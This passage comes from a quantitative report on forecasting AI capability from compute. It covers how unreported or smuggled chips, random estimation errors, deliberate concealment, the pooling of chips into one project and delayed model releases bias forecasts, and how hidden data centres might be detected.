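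A reserve that has been running for years could give a larger advantage, because experiments also produce better algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, an actor with three times the experimental compute eventually has algorithms about 2.8 times as efficient, if it doesn't share them. Its effective compute would then be 8.5 times as large, which would add about 12 points at the 15-fold rate (own arithmetic). That is close to the upper bound, but the advantage takes a long time to build up.

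Unreported chips cause their full error in a forecast only when their owner also keeps its models private, or has just acquired the chips and hasn't yet used them for training. If the owner releases its models, outsiders can test them. When the models keep scoring higher than the laboratory's reported chips predict, forecasters will mistakenly conclude that the laboratory is unusually efficient, but their estimate of its capability will be roughly right.

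China is the most important real case. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a forecaster who used ChinaTalk's median estimates but left out smuggled and rented chips would overstate China's expected lag by about three months (this report's calculation).

### How random errors flatten a slope

The errors described so far all make compute look too small. Estimates can also be wrong at random, some too high and others too low, and these errors bias a fitted slope towards zero rather than cancelling out.

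Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and an analyst fits a line to noisy estimates of compute. The laboratories with the highest estimates tend to include some whose estimates are too high, so their models are worse than a laboratory of that size should have. At the bottom, the models tend to be better than expected. The noise spreads the points out sideways without spreading them vertically, and the line through them becomes flatter. Statisticians call this the errors-in-variables problem. If the errors are independent of the true values,

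$$\text{fitted slope} = \text{true slope}\times\frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values}+\text{variance of errors}}$$

Noise in the capability scores has no such effect. It makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it.

The five leading laboratories show how large the effect could be. The base-10 logarithms of Epoch AI's medians for December 2025 have a variance of 0.0325. If the errors in these logarithms are normally distributed, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the width of each laboratory's interval gives its error variance. These error variances average 0.0095, which is 29% of the observed variance. A slope fitted to the medians would then be about 30% too low and would need to be multiplied by 1.4 (own arithmetic).

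This correction assumes that the medians scatter around the true values, like readings from an imprecise instrument. But some of the inputs to Epoch AI's estimates are judgements. For example, an analyst who doesn't know how companies divide their chips might assume the same plausible share for each company. The true values then scatter around the estimate, which is the reverse of what the correction assumes. Errors of this kind, called Berkson errors, don't bias the slope of a straight-line fit.

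Epoch AI's medians contain both classical and Berkson error. The estimate for OpenAI is based on disclosed power figures and resembles a direct measurement. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend more on judgement and account for about two-thirds of the error variance. If the errors in those two estimates are entirely Berkson, the slope is only about 10% too low (own arithmetic). Errors shared by all five laboratories, such as a wrong figure for the power an H100 needs, move every point in the same direction and have little effect on the slope.

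The correction hardly matters with so few laboratories. A line through the four with ECI scores given earlier (all but Meta) has a slope of 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to 30 (own arithmetic).

The flattening is also much weaker when the true values are further apart. If the training compute of a set of models has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and most estimates are within a factor of two of the truth, the slope is only about 4% too low (own arithmetic). Regressions across hundreds of models are therefore less affected than comparisons of rival laboratories.

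Whether to correct a flattened slope depends on how it will be used. A forecaster who will apply it to next year's estimates, with the same kind of noise, should not correct it, because it already allows for high estimates being partly due to random error. Correction is needed to predict what would happen if a laboratory actually got ten times as many chips.

### Deliberate hiding

The formula for random errors fails when actors choose what to hide. An ambitious laboratory has more reason than others to conceal its chips, so the size of the error depends on the quantity being measured.

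Suppose one laboratory has ten times as much compute as another and scores 12.8 points higher. If the larger laboratory hides half its chips, its reported advantage is fivefold, and the estimated slope of score against log compute is 43% too steep. If the smaller one hides half instead, the reported advantage is twentyfold and the slope is 23% too flat (own arithmetic). Collecting more data doesn't help, and the forecaster can't choose the right correction without knowing who is hiding chips.

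*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement between the United States and China to monitor AI chips. The project estimates that a Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. The range is an 80% interval and assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently.

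Even at the top of that range, leaving out 1.4% of the world total would shift a forecast by only 0.2 ECI points. But 1.4% of the roughly 33 million H100e sold by mid-2026 is about 460,000, enough to perform 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is almost six times Epoch AI's rough estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The 33,000 H100e at the bottom of the range could perform about three times the estimate for GPT-5 (own arithmetic).

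A large training run doesn't guarantee a leading model, since a secret project would also need researchers, data and chips for experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a hidden project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The calculation assumes an agreement that also slows the algorithmic progress a secret project could copy. Without such an agreement, the project could copy more from others, but its rivals would also move faster.

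### When chips move to one project

Even reported chips can make a forecast wrong if their use changes. At the end of 2025, more than half of the chips in operation were probably outside the five leading laboratories, and each laboratory used only part of its own fleet for its largest run. If a laboratory raised the share of its chips in that run from 5% to 50%, the run would become ten times as large without any new chips (own arithmetic).

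Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project in the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest to date when the article appeared. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so an increase of that size would normally take almost four years. The run would need about 32 million H100e to finish in 90 days, roughly everything sold by mid-2026, or about 8 million to finish in a year (own arithmetic). The estimate assumes ample political support and spending at a share of GDP similar to that of the original Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme.

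*Additional research for Plan A* describes a related objection to the plan from Tom Davidson. Plan A lets the world build many more chips, while rules prevent most of them from being used for the riskiest research. If the rules collapsed, developers could quickly redirect those chips, which Davidson calls "dry tinder".

The chip count would not change in any of these cases, because the total always included these chips. The past relation between that total and capability comes from years when nobody pooled the chips.

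### When the models are hidden too

A laboratory that conceals its compute may also withhold its best models, and the two errors can then offset each other. For the actor that hides two-thirds of its compute, the lower estimate is that the hidden compute is worth 6 points. If the actor also releases each model five months late, its public score is about 6 points too low (own arithmetic). Its reported compute and public score then still fall on the fitted line, so a good fit can't rule out this kind of hiding.

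A constant delay in releasing models doesn't affect the measured rate of progress, for the same reason that a constant hidden share doesn't, but a growing delay makes progress look slower than it is. If laboratories go from releasing models two months late to six months late within a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in that year, and a true gain of 15 points looks like 10 (own arithmetic).

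The delay could grow when forecasters most need current information. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that companies probably wouldn't release many models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on going faster. IFP also warns that automating AI research within a leading company could widen the gap between its internal and public models. Neither source provides measurements of this, and companies that need revenue to pay for chips have a strong reason to keep releasing models.

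### Are large reserves too expensive to hide?

One could object that a large reserve costs too much to leave idle and would show up in power use or suppliers' accounts.

Keeping chips in reserve is expensive. One million H100e of recent Nvidia chips costs about $20 billion. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, a company that buys them and leaves them in a warehouse for a year has paid $4.6 billion more than if it had waited. It could also have rented them out that year for about $13 billion at $1.50 per H100e an hour, or $39 billion at the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX (own arithmetic). For comparison, OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI.

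Smuggled chips are even more expensive to waste, because their resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. In the alleged Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers provided about 141,000 H100e, or about $18,000 per H100e (own arithmetic).

This is a convincing argument that a company wouldn't keep a large idle reserve for long. It is weaker for a government, which might accept the cost as it does for other military stockpiles. It also doesn't apply to hidden chips that are running, which make up most of what outsiders can't attribute. These include chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

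Running chips need power, which makes them easier to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. It also notes that a state could generate that much covertly, since reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, and that the computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. A reserve with fixed computing power therefore becomes easier to hide. But a reserve that keeps pace with a world stock growing 2.6-fold a year needs about 1.6 times as much power each year (own arithmetic), so it becomes harder to hide.

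*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be and still be found by outsiders. At about 10,000 H100e, or 10 megawatts, a site needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One classifier of satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100e fit into a shipping container.

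Koopmanschap and Barten also use supply records to estimate an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million H100e in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They acknowledge that a state trying to conceal its sites might still hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

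An actor could split a reserve among many small sites, but splitting a million H100e into groups of 1,000 would require a thousand sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that such a network would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it. Data-centre suppliers also keep documents that could reveal undeclared sites.

These checks work much better for a government with inspectors than for a forecaster with public data. The AI Futures Project claims that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips, but this assumes access to the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies track foreign compute much as they track fissile material, but the public might never see the results. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they don't show who is using it. The checks therefore make a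 secret reserve of several million H100e unlikely, but forecasters could still easily be wrong about who uses known chips.

### Forecasting with a range for hidden compute

A forecaster can give hidden compute a probability distribution after checking what the data already include. The world total, for example, includes smuggled Nvidia chips, but a count of China's legal imports and domestic production doesn't. If the hidden share was constant over the years used to fit the relation between compute and capability, the fit already allows for it, and only a change in that share needs a distribution.

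Estimating the range is harder because it depends on how much hiding goes undetected. For smuggled chips, Epoch AI's range of detection rates alone would allow a total of anywhere from 350,000 to 2.8 million H100e (own arithmetic, before allowing for false allegations). Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching one repeat offender can expose earlier deals. A second estimate from different evidence helps rule out the extremes.

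The range should also be lopsided, since an actor can have much more compute than it reports but rarely has much less. Suppose that a forecaster expects an actor's best model to score 160, with a standard deviation of 3 points. They then allow a 20% chance that it has 1.5 times its reported compute and a 10% chance that it has three times as much, all of it newly available for training. At 12.8 points per tenfold, the forecast changes as follows (own arithmetic):

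| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported compute only | 155.1 | 160.0 | 164.9 |
| With possible hidden compute | 155.5 | 160.9 | 167.3 |

Hidden compute of this size hardly moves the forecast's median, but it raises the top of the range by more than two points. Forecasters can nearly ignore it if they care mainly about the most likely outcome, but not if they have to prepare for a surprise.

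The upper limit on what an actor could do depends only on the top of the range. ChinaTalk's median estimate for China, 2.8 million H100e, would allow a run of 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days if the country pooled every chip. The top of its range, 4.8 million, would allow 3.0 × 10^28. The same uncertainty has less effect on forecast dates. Moving from the bottom of the range, 1.8 million, to the top changes the expected lag by about four months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year (own arithmetic).

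If a government or company suddenly pooled its chips, the largest training run could grow tenfold or more within months, which doesn't fit into a smooth forecast range. A forecaster can handle this better by separately estimating the probability that such pooling happens by a given date and the capability that would result if it did. The forecaster can then raise that probability if cloud companies start cancelling customers' contracts, or if a laboratory stops releasing models but keeps buying chips.
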